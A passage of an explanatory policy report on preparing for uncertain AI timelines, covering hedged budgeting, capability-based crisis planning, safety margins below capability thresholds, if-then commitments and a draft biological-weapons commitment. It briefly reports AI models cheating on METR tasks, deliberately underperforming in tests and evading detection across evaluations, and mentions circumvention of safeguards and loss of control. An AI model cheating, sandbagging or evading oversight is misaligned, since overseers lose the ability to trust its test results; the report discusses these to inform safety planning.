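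The training programme is almost as good as the institute on Kokotajlo's forecast and clearly better on Ord's, so a government that takes both forecasts seriously should probably prefer it. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to choose one option over another. If the probability of later dates is split evenly between 2035 and 2050, the institute is better when the chance of a crossing in 2028 is above 29%. The two ministries can then argue about whether the chance is above 29%, which is easier than agreeing on a whole forecast.

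### RAND's grouping of policies

Most governments will want several measures, which don't all have to start at the same time. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are valuable on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. They then match broad areas of policy to the evidence that should prompt action in each.

| Policies | When to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable on any timeline | Now | Technical expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums |
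| Dependent on a timeline | While the assumed dates remain plausible | Strict safety requirements in the near term (assumes early arrival); waiting to see how jobs change (assumes late arrival) |
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a capability | Protection against models that could help design pathogens |
| Innovation | Continuously | Research funding, computing infrastructure, training |
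| Economic adjustment | When effects on jobs, wages or productivity appear | Retraining, unemployment insurance |

A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not its developer sells it. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. They can usually wait for economic evidence before responding to job losses, but only if the disruption spreads over years. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government would have to prepare them in advance and activate them when the evidence arrives.

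Sarma and colleagues also name deployment as a separate stage, between the demonstration of a capability and the transformation of society, but they assign no group of policies to it. Product safety rules would fit there, since the harms they address depend on how many people use a system and for what. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. The emergency rules in the example depend on a timeline because they start on a fixed date. If they started only when a model showed a dangerous capability, they would be much less burdensome if the threshold were crossed late.

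### Arcadia Impact's pilot of capability-based planning

Military planners have long used capability-based planning, in which they work out what an organisation must be able to do across many possible crises. Isaak Mengesha led a pilot applying this method to AI. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), he argued that developers' safety policies can control one company's releases but adapt poorly to wider shocks. The pilot team, at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, examined what governments would need to do in such a shock.

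Mengesha and colleagues began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no distinctions, which gave eight combinations per threat. For biological attacks, the distinctions were whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authorisation, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. The team looked for scenarios across all the combinations, and preferred the more severe one where several fitted. They prioritised variety over likelihood because an unplanned collection can be badly skewed. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

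They then defined 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
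- How effective would it be, on a three-point scale?
- How much harm or cost would its use cause, on a three-point scale?

The team compared five rules for turning the answers into priorities. One, for example, counted the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, and another counted only those in which it has no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government that funded only capabilities that are useful almost everywhere could be well coordinated but unable to stop the system causing the crisis.

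The agreement among the other rules is less impressive than it seems, because some similarity was inevitable. All five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, and three are stricter versions of the other two.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's limits. They rated each of the 13 capabilities it covered at most twice, and assigned the scores themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments from each complete set of raters. Where no government has ever acted, the scores are informed guesses. A different team would also have chosen different scenarios. Counting every scenario equally gives more weight to the types of threat that appear most often, so adding more cyberattacks would raise the priority of whatever helps against them. The method produces a rough order of priorities but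 cannot determine a budget. It also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would have to check which capabilities it has.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Governments and funders can pay for both quick and slow measures, but must decide how much to spend on each. In Forethought's essay, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, while people who already specialise in AI risk may do too much.

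Ord argues for slower work because it can compound. Founding a research field or an organisation may achieve little in three years but a great deal in fifteen. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Suppose a project has no value once the threshold is crossed, and p is the chance of a crossing before the project pays off. To match an immediate alternative in expected value, the project must be 1 / (1 − p) times as valuable if it pays off in time. For a five-year project, that is 1.25 times on Ord's forecast and roughly 2.3 times on Kokotajlo's. Many good long-term projects could meet even the higher figure. Ord guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time once AI is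 considered.

Probability may be the wrong guide to this division, because the same effort can achieve more in some futures than in others. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin proposes weighting each period by the share of important AI decisions that will fall in it, multiplied by one's leverage, or how much one's work could influence those decisions. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 100%.

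| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The shares are rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation. Levin borrows Greenblatt's reasons for expecting more leverage soon: few people work on the problem yet, and they can aim their efforts at known companies, techniques and political leaders. Levin applies the weights to a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective in a policy career. The degree is worthwhile without the leverage figures but not with them, because the student would miss the years with the highest weight.

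Levin concedes that the leverage figures could be "totally wrong", because they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. If early leverage is 1.5 instead of 3, and late leverage is 2/3 instead of 1/3, the weight before 2029 falls from 44% to 24%, and the period after 2036 has the highest weight, at 28%. The argument is also weaker for governments than for individuals. One more researcher matters less once governments take AI risk seriously, but a government deciding whether to do so is one of the actors that the argument assumes will get involved late.

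In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already questioned the case for concentrating on early dates. They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They roughly estimate that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely in the earlier case. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points then.

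MacAskill and Taylor's advice differs by type of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because few projects can make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. People working on other problems, such as AI-enabled coups, might do best to plan for about 2045. Waiting also lets resources grow. At the 10–25% a year that MacAskill and Taylor report for the effective altruism movement, resources would double in eight years at the low end and grow sixfold at the high end, if the movement does not fade or change its aims. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured early dates.

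The best budget depends on both these weights and how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If each doubling of spending on a period brings the same extra benefit, the best budget shares equal the weights, and 44% would go to preparing for a crossing before 2029 under Levin's figures. If extra spending never became less useful, all the money should go to the period with the highest weight. Returns usually diminish in practice, which is a good reason to fund some work for every period, even when one seems much more important.

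### Are any measures free of regret?

Taken literally, a no-regret measure must be the best choice in every future. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations where such a choice exists "rare and uninteresting". In the Arcadia pilot, however, a capability can count as no-regret even if its side effects are "significant", as long as they are not severe. A more practical test is whether a measure is worth its cost at every plausible date of AI's arrival, and whether it could do harm at any of them.

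Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking in advance which contacts officials have at AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. They describe both measures as nearly free, and both are useful whenever a threshold is crossed. Testing capacity is also useful at any date, but it is a continuing expense. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years. An institute that keeps using old tests could falsely reassure officials, which might be worse than having no tests.

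It is harder to argue that support for innovation is safe whether AI arrives early or late. Sarma and colleagues want this support to continue regardless of forecasts, but also observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding, which may accelerate AI development. If extra funding brought every date in Kokotajlo's forecast forward by a year, the chance of crossing the threshold before January 2029 would rise from 28% to nearly 40%, and there would be less time to prepare safeguards. Funding testing and security research carries less of this risk than funding more capable models.

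Export controls on advanced chips could help if AI arrives early and backfire if it arrives late. Ord warns that by 2035 China could have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, partly in response to the controls. Public warnings can also backfire, because an official who wins support by naming an early year may lose that support if the year passes uneventfully, just when preparations that take longer need funding.

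A government can hold the power to cut off a widely used AI system at little expense for years, but using that power could interrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on the system. Officials can reduce that harm by finding out in advance who relies on each system and arranging substitutes. These preparations would also help in an ordinary outage.

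## How far below a threshold to act

Even a ready safeguard will take effect late if it is triggered only when a model reaches the capability threshold, because testing the model, reaching a decision and activating the safeguard all take time. The safety margin, the distance below the threshold at which action begins, has to cover this delay as well as test errors.

### The margin formula

Suppose the ability that evaluators measure doubles every D months, and up to M months can pass between a model reaching the trigger and the safeguard working. In that time the ability grows by a factor of 2^(M/D). The trigger therefore belongs at

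threshold / (2^(M/D) × e),

where e is an allowance for elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do in a test. If better prompts and tools would double the measured ability, e is 2.

M is the sum of four periods: the interval between tests, the time to run a test, the time to decide what to do, and the activation time. The whole interval between tests counts because a developer's newest model may reach the trigger the day after a test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. With two months between tests, half a month each for testing and deciding, and three months for activation, M is six months.

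If D is 4 and M is 6, the ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, before the safeguard works. A twofold allowance for elicitation raises the margin to 5.7. If the threshold is the ability to complete software tasks that take a human expert 100 hours, action should begin when AI can complete tasks that take the expert about 18 hours.

Half a month is optimistic for a disputed decision. If deciding takes four months, as it may have for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, M is 9.5 and the margin, including the allowance, is a factor of about 10.

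Shortening the delay is often better than widening the margin. A developer can also hold back a release until its safeguards work. Activation time then no longer matters for misuse by the public, but it still matters for theft of the model weights and misuse inside the company.

#### Using measured doubling times

METR's 50% time horizon suits the formula well. It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. A six-month delay then requires a factor of 2.6, or 5.3 with the twofold allowance. Over METR's full record, which starts in 2019, the doubling time was 196.5 days, which would reduce the factor from 2.6 to 1.9.

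Even the faster January figure may now be too slow, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggested a roughly twofold speed-up. The table shows the margin for a six-month delay across the range of that estimate, assuming time horizons' growth has sped up by the same amount.

| Pace, compared with the January estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Margin with a twofold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
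| The same | 4.3 months | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.3 months | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Twice as fast | 2.2 months | 6.9 | 14 |
| 3 times as fast | 1.4 months | 18 | 36 |

Doubling the pace squares the growth factor, so a margin that was ample a year ago can become far too small. Developers should recalculate the margin whenever they have a new estimate of the pace.

### Measurement error and elicitation

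Estimates of how fast models improve are more reliable than estimates of what one model can do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

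An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor does no harm if the threshold and the trigger are both measured in hours on METR's tasks, because it affects both equally. It does matter when the threshold comes from a judgement about real work or real attacks, and the margin then needs to be wider to allow for it.

Equal multiples on this scale are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to work out how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trigger at 5 minutes would therefore have given almost no warning of a threshold at 30 minutes. The relationship is much steadier elsewhere on the scale, so the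 formula is safer for today's models, which are well past 30 minutes.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models that fail without tools often succeed when testers set them up better. According to the audit, a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the set-up is really a claim about the test configuration.

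Good evaluators work hard to elicit a model's capabilities. METR starts each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses suitable software tools and fixes spurious failures before it runs the main test. But a criminal may have months to find better methods, and can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

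A planner can estimate e from older models. If evaluators first measured a model's time horizon at two hours, then measured the same model at five hours a year later with better tools, the right value of e for that model would have been 2.5. This method fails if a model deliberately does badly in tests. OpenAI's second risk tier for loss of control covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and no fixed multiple can correct the scores of such a model.

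### Deriving a threshold from acceptable risk

A well-calculated margin is of little use if the threshold itself is in the wrong place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose deriving capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. A regulator or company first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. Analysts then work out how AI abilities could lead to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

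In a very simple version, n groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, each success causes a loss L, and society accepts extra expected losses of A per year. AI may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most

A / (nL).

With 50 groups, a loss of $1 billion per success and an accepted extra loss of $100 million a year, the limit is 0.2 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of ability that would give attackers that much help. If the developer offers the model only to vetted customers and only five of the groups can get access, the limit rises to 2 percentage points. The same model might therefore be acceptable under a restricted release but not under an open one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also starts from expected harm and takes release conditions into account.

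The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If estimates of the number of groups range from 10 to 200, the limit ranges from 1 point down to 0.05. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties. Data on biological risks are scarcer, and the method still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making a weapon. For automated AI research, the paper instead uses a simple threshold based on the rate of AI progress.

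Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to determine release decisions. They advise companies to use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. They also observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example when attackers cannot access the model or society has strengthened its defences.

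Planners should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If analysts have already lowered the threshold because they are unsure how many attackers there are, the margin below it doesn't need to account for that uncertainty again.

### How developers and the EU have set margins

The first margins relied on effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase and a sixfold margin. A model just short of the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for growth during testing. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year called for tests after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

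A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it could schedule these tests in advance. But Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and better tools or further training can make a model more capable with little extra computing power. Anthropic therefore also planned to test every three months.

Google DeepMind later described its margin in terms of test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its plan for early-warning tests, each with an alert level meant to show when a model might reach a capability threshold before the next risk assessment. If progress makes this margin too small, the company may test more often or change the alert level. Both responses are sensible because the first reduces M and the second widens the margin, but the wording leaves them to the company's discretion. The review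 gave the company 50% for justifying its elicitation methods because the company committed to intensive elicitation but did not show that its tests would match the efforts of likely attackers.

The EU's code of practice makes a margin part of every decision about whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the margin to allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The formula above leaves out this last problem because it assumes that a safeguard works once it is active. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but developers must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. Officials can then ask what delay, pace of progress and elicitation allowance a developer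 has assumed.

#### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

OpenAI's example of a safety margin has no number either. The company writes that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had done so, even without direct evidence. Under this rule, action begins when tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025.

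The rule works well for tests that can show a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. OpenAI says that a low score on some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that it has. Without the rule, a developer could treat an ambiguous high score as permission to continue.

The rule is difficult to apply strictly, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. If tests can't rule out a capability, the rule, read literally, would cover almost every advanced model. OpenAI avoids this by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, but outsiders then can't predict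 when it will act. OpenAI also says it has followed the rule but doesn't promise to do so every time. A developer could make the rule firmer by stating a probability in advance, for example by treating a threshold as crossed unless its evaluators put the chance that it has been crossed below 10%.

### How quickly a gap can close

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had completed the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

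*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also notes that its ranges lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. The results therefore don't prove that the models could break into such a network, but AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability.

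Suppose a government had chosen the April result as its trigger and the defeat of Zero Energy as its threshold. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the trigger. A safeguard with a total delay of six months would have been ready about a month early, but one with a total delay of nine months would have been late. The true warning time was probably shorter, because GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models, may have been able to beat the range for some time before anyone tried it.

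Test designers also have to allow for progress while they build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.4 in five months. If designers aim just beyond today's best model, newer models will already be able to pass the test by the time it is ready.

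Governments may have a little longer to prepare for criminals who depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that these models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests, and it has since measured smaller gaps. If the lag were four months, a planner could subtract four months from M for measures aimed only at the misuse of open-weight models. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. The lag also offers no protection against someone who steals the weights of a leading model.

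### False alarms and misses

Every doubling of the margin makes a developer act D months earlier. When D is 4, a twofold allowance for elicitation leads to four months of early readiness if it turns out to be unnecessary, and leaving it out leads to four months of exposure if it was needed. This is the same trade-off as in choosing a readiness date, so the planner should choose a margin whose chance of being too small is h / (h + u), where h and u are again the yearly costs of early readiness and of exposure.

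Suppose a planner's best estimate of the margin needed is a factor of 5.7, or 2.5 doublings. The planner is unsure about this and describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is one doubling. The rule then gives these margins:

| Yearly cost of exposure, compared with early readiness | Accepted chance that the margin is too small | Margin | Months of progress covered, if D is 4 |
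|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 5.7 | 10 |
| Twice as much | 33% | 7.6 | 12 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 14 | 15 |

A developer can justify taking less burdensome measures further below a threshold, so it should have several triggers. An early trigger could start more thorough testing, while a later one restricts who can use the model. If the early trigger turns out to be a false alarm, the developer loses a few weeks of evaluators' time but doesn't have to withdraw a product.

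False alarms can do lasting damage if officials or developers learn to ignore alarms. But people may also overestimate how common false alarms are. When exposure is nine times as bad as early readiness, the safeguard should be ready too early in nine cases out of ten, and each time critics can point to months when nobody needed it. Misses are less visible, since it may take a serious incident to reveal that a model below the trigger was dangerous. A record of early alarms is therefore not good evidence that the margin is too wide.

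### When progress jumps or a test saturates

The formula assumes steady growth, but developers release models in discrete steps. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The time horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, whereas growth at METR's January doubling time would have given a factor of 1.5. In mid-January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered this much too conservative.

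A planner can allow for such jumps by using the largest recent step in place of average growth between tests. If evaluators test each new model, releases are 2.5 months apart, and the other delays add 3.5 months, the factor becomes 2.4 × 2^(3.5/4), or 4.4, instead of 2.8. The twofold allowance raises it to 8.8. This protects only against jumps no larger than the largest recent one.

Pass-or-fail tests make jumps in capability harder to foresee. The success rate on Zero Energy went from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for the next model tested, so evaluators could not have told from the success rate alone that a model was close to crossing the threshold. They can get earlier warning by recording how many steps of an attack a model completes before it fails.

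Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With a margin of a factor of 5.7, evaluators can therefore use these tasks to warn reliably of thresholds only up to about 90 hours. A threshold of 100 hours needs a trigger at 18 hours, which is above the range METR can measure reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so evaluators could not confidently tell whether the model had passed that trigger.

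Cheating can add to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. The first is below the 18-hour trigger, the second is above it, and the third is above the 100-hour threshold itself.

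Widening the margin does not fix a saturated test. Lowering the trigger to 10 hours would bring it back within the range the test can measure, but the best models have already passed that point, so the developer would have to act immediately. It could do so under OpenAI's rule because it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, it needs harder tests or different evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, which OpenAI also uses. Both usually take longer than running an existing automated test.

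## Writing commitments triggered by an observed crossing

A trigger and a safety margin are useful only if someone has promised to act on them. An if-then commitment specifies a capability and the measure it triggers, but no date, so people whose forecasts differ by decades can agree on the same text. They still need a forecast, but only to have the measure ready in time.

### What a promise without a date still needs from a forecast

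Painter (2025), who directs policy at METR, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that if-then commitments let people avoid the debate about the speed of AI progress. Painter reasons that people who think dangerous capabilities are far away or imaginary should expect the commitment to require no safeguards, while people who expect those capabilities next year get a response agreed in advance.

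This compromise works best for measures that a developer can switch on quickly. If a measure still needs L months of work when the trigger goes off, and the model will probably reach the threshold w months later, keeping the promise means pausing for L − w months, or not at all if w is at least L. With six months of warning, a classifier that takes four months needs no pause. A secure site that takes three years needs a pause of two and a half years, and few developers would keep a promise that required such a long pause. If the site already exists and takes three months to activate, no pause is needed.

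Sceptics therefore cannot limit their costs to testing when a measure has long-lead items, because someone has to pay for those items before any crossing. The starting rule given earlier requires a forecast to determine when to begin. Mengesha and colleagues write that if-then commitments only "partially escape" the reliance on prediction.

A promise may also encourage companies to prepare. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff after making one, because their leaders realise that a missing safeguard could delay the next model. Painter is not a neutral observer, having helped companies write these policies, and companies that hire more staff still have to develop safeguards that work.

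### Adaptive planning on the Thames

Flood planners already use adaptive planning to prepare for thresholds they cannot date. They agree on which indicators to watch and which levels call for action, then make each decision only when it is due. London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan applies this approach to the walls along the river and to the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that keeps storm surges out of the city.

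Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, set out the method while the plan was still in preparation:

1. Choose indicators that people can measure, such as mean sea level or the number of times the barrier closes each year.
2. Find the level of each indicator at which the existing defences stop giving enough protection.
3. List the possible responses and estimate how long each takes to plan and build.
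4. Project when the indicator will reach that level, and subtract the lead time to get the date for a decision.
5. Move that date earlier to allow for uncertainty.

If an indicator now stands at X, rises by r a year and calls for action at X*, a response with lead time L needs a decision in

(X* − X) / r − L years.

The Environment Agency tries to keep the barrier's closures to an average of 50 a year to leave time for maintenance, according to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. If closures averaged 20 a year and rose by one each year, they would reach 50 in 30 years. If raising the river walls took 15 years, the decision to raise them would be due in 15. If closures rose by two a year instead, they would reach 50 in 15 years, and the decision would be due today. The limit can change even when closures are this easy to count; Ramsbottom and Reeder had assumed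 it was 70.

*How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, by Reeder and Ranger, explains that the planners began with the points at which London's flood defences would fail and then turned to climate projections. They initially tested their options against a 4.2-metre rise in extreme water levels by 2100. Later modelling cut this worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 centimetres, but the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

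Better projections did change later deadlines. Brand and Haigh report that a new model of barrier closures brought the first raising of London's walls forward from 2065 to 2050. The required heights do not change when deadlines move, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Similarly, under an if-then commitment, a new forecast changes when the developer should start preparing but not what it has promised.

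The agency had more trouble estimating lead times. It expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070 and originally planned to choose a successor by 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved that choice to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval, and raised the planning time for walls downstream from 5 years to 10–15. The existing barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build after the 1953 floods, so allowing 20 years for its successor was optimistic from the start. Until it chooses, the agency intends to secure the right to land for every option.

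Thirty years may also be too long. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates close more often than expected. The IET, an engineering institution, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. With a 30-year lead time, the decision is due in 2030 for a 2060 replacement and was due in 2020 for a 2050 one. The agency had been monitoring the estuary throughout, but monitoring cannot prompt a decision in time if it gives less warning than the lead time.

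AI planners have a harder version of this problem. Sea level rises slowly and anyone can measure it, so the Environment Agency can review its indicators every five years. AI models first defeated AISI's small simulated network only seven months before they defeated its hardest one. Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that even on a river, changes may not show up in monitoring until it is too late to respond. They recommended staying in close touch with forecasters and, in some cases, starting design work early to shorten the lead time, and both suggestions apply to AI.

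### Karnofsky's 2024 design

METR developed the idea for AI companies in early 2023, with advice from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others, and the first companies published policies late that year. In 2024 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised to write similar policies, and Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20 by February 2025.

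Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such commitments, set out a general design for them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The design has four parts: a capability, a test for it, a required measure, and a rule for what happens if the measure is missing.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, as he calls it, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting this advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should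 neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

The most informative test would be to give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they could make a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators need substitutes. They can set novices a harmless laboratory task with similar difficulties, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human specialist advise novices by chat, then check whether a model answers the recorded questions as well as the specialist did. The cheapest substitute is a set of exam questions, which can show that a weak model is far from the threshold but is little help in judging a strong one.

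Karnofsky thinks this design suits catastrophes that people can prevent in advance, but is a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) adds that it suits safeguards that are hard to put in place. A developer should adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. He also looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of causing more than $100 billion.

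### A complete commitment

The draft below turns Karnofsky's example into a promise that a developer could sign. The deadlines and the 50% score are illustrative.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Threshold | With the model's help, a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience, would have at least a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon. |
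| Who tests | An outside evaluator, named in advance, tests the strongest model every two months with its safeguards off. Each round takes at most two weeks. |
| What evidence counts | The trigger goes off if the model's advice matches a specialist's on half of the questions recorded in a harmless laboratory exercise. It also goes off if the evaluator cannot put the chance of a crossing below 10%, or cannot finish on time. |
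| Who decides | The evaluator declares that the trigger has gone off. The developer's board has two weeks to overrule the evaluator, and must publish its reasons. If the board does nothing, the declaration stands. |
| Deadline | The measures must work within three months of the board's deadline. |
| Action | The developer moves the weights to a secure site that it has already built, and installs classifiers that block advice on weapons. Until both measures work, it does not release the model or train a stronger one. If it misses the deadline, it takes every copy offline. |
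| Preparation | Every six months, the developer publishes the result of a drill showing whether it could still meet the three-month deadline. |
| Verification | Within the three months, a second outside team tries to steal the weights and to obtain the forbidden advice. The measures count as working only if the team fails at both. |
| Lifting | The developer may lift the measures if a controlled laboratory trial shows that novices using the model would have well under a 10% chance of success, or if outside defences such as DNA synthesis screening have reduced the chance that far. The evaluator must agree. |

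The periods for testing, deciding and activating total six months, including the two months between tests. This is the delay used earlier to calculate the safety margin, and the developer would set the trigger score accordingly.

This draft allows the measures to be imposed on quick evidence but requires slow evidence to lift them. It protects the public while a laboratory trial runs, and the burden of waiting falls on the developer, which gives it a reason to prepare trials in advance. However, a harmless model could stay restricted for months.

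The preparation clause is the only one that depends on a forecast. Without it, a developer could sign the promise, prepare nothing, and discover when the trigger is met that it has promised a pause of several years.

### Companies, national laws and treaties

The same clauses can appear in a company policy, a law or a treaty, but different people would declare a crossing and enforce the response.

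| | Company promise | National law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | One developer | Every developer the law covers | Every state that signs |
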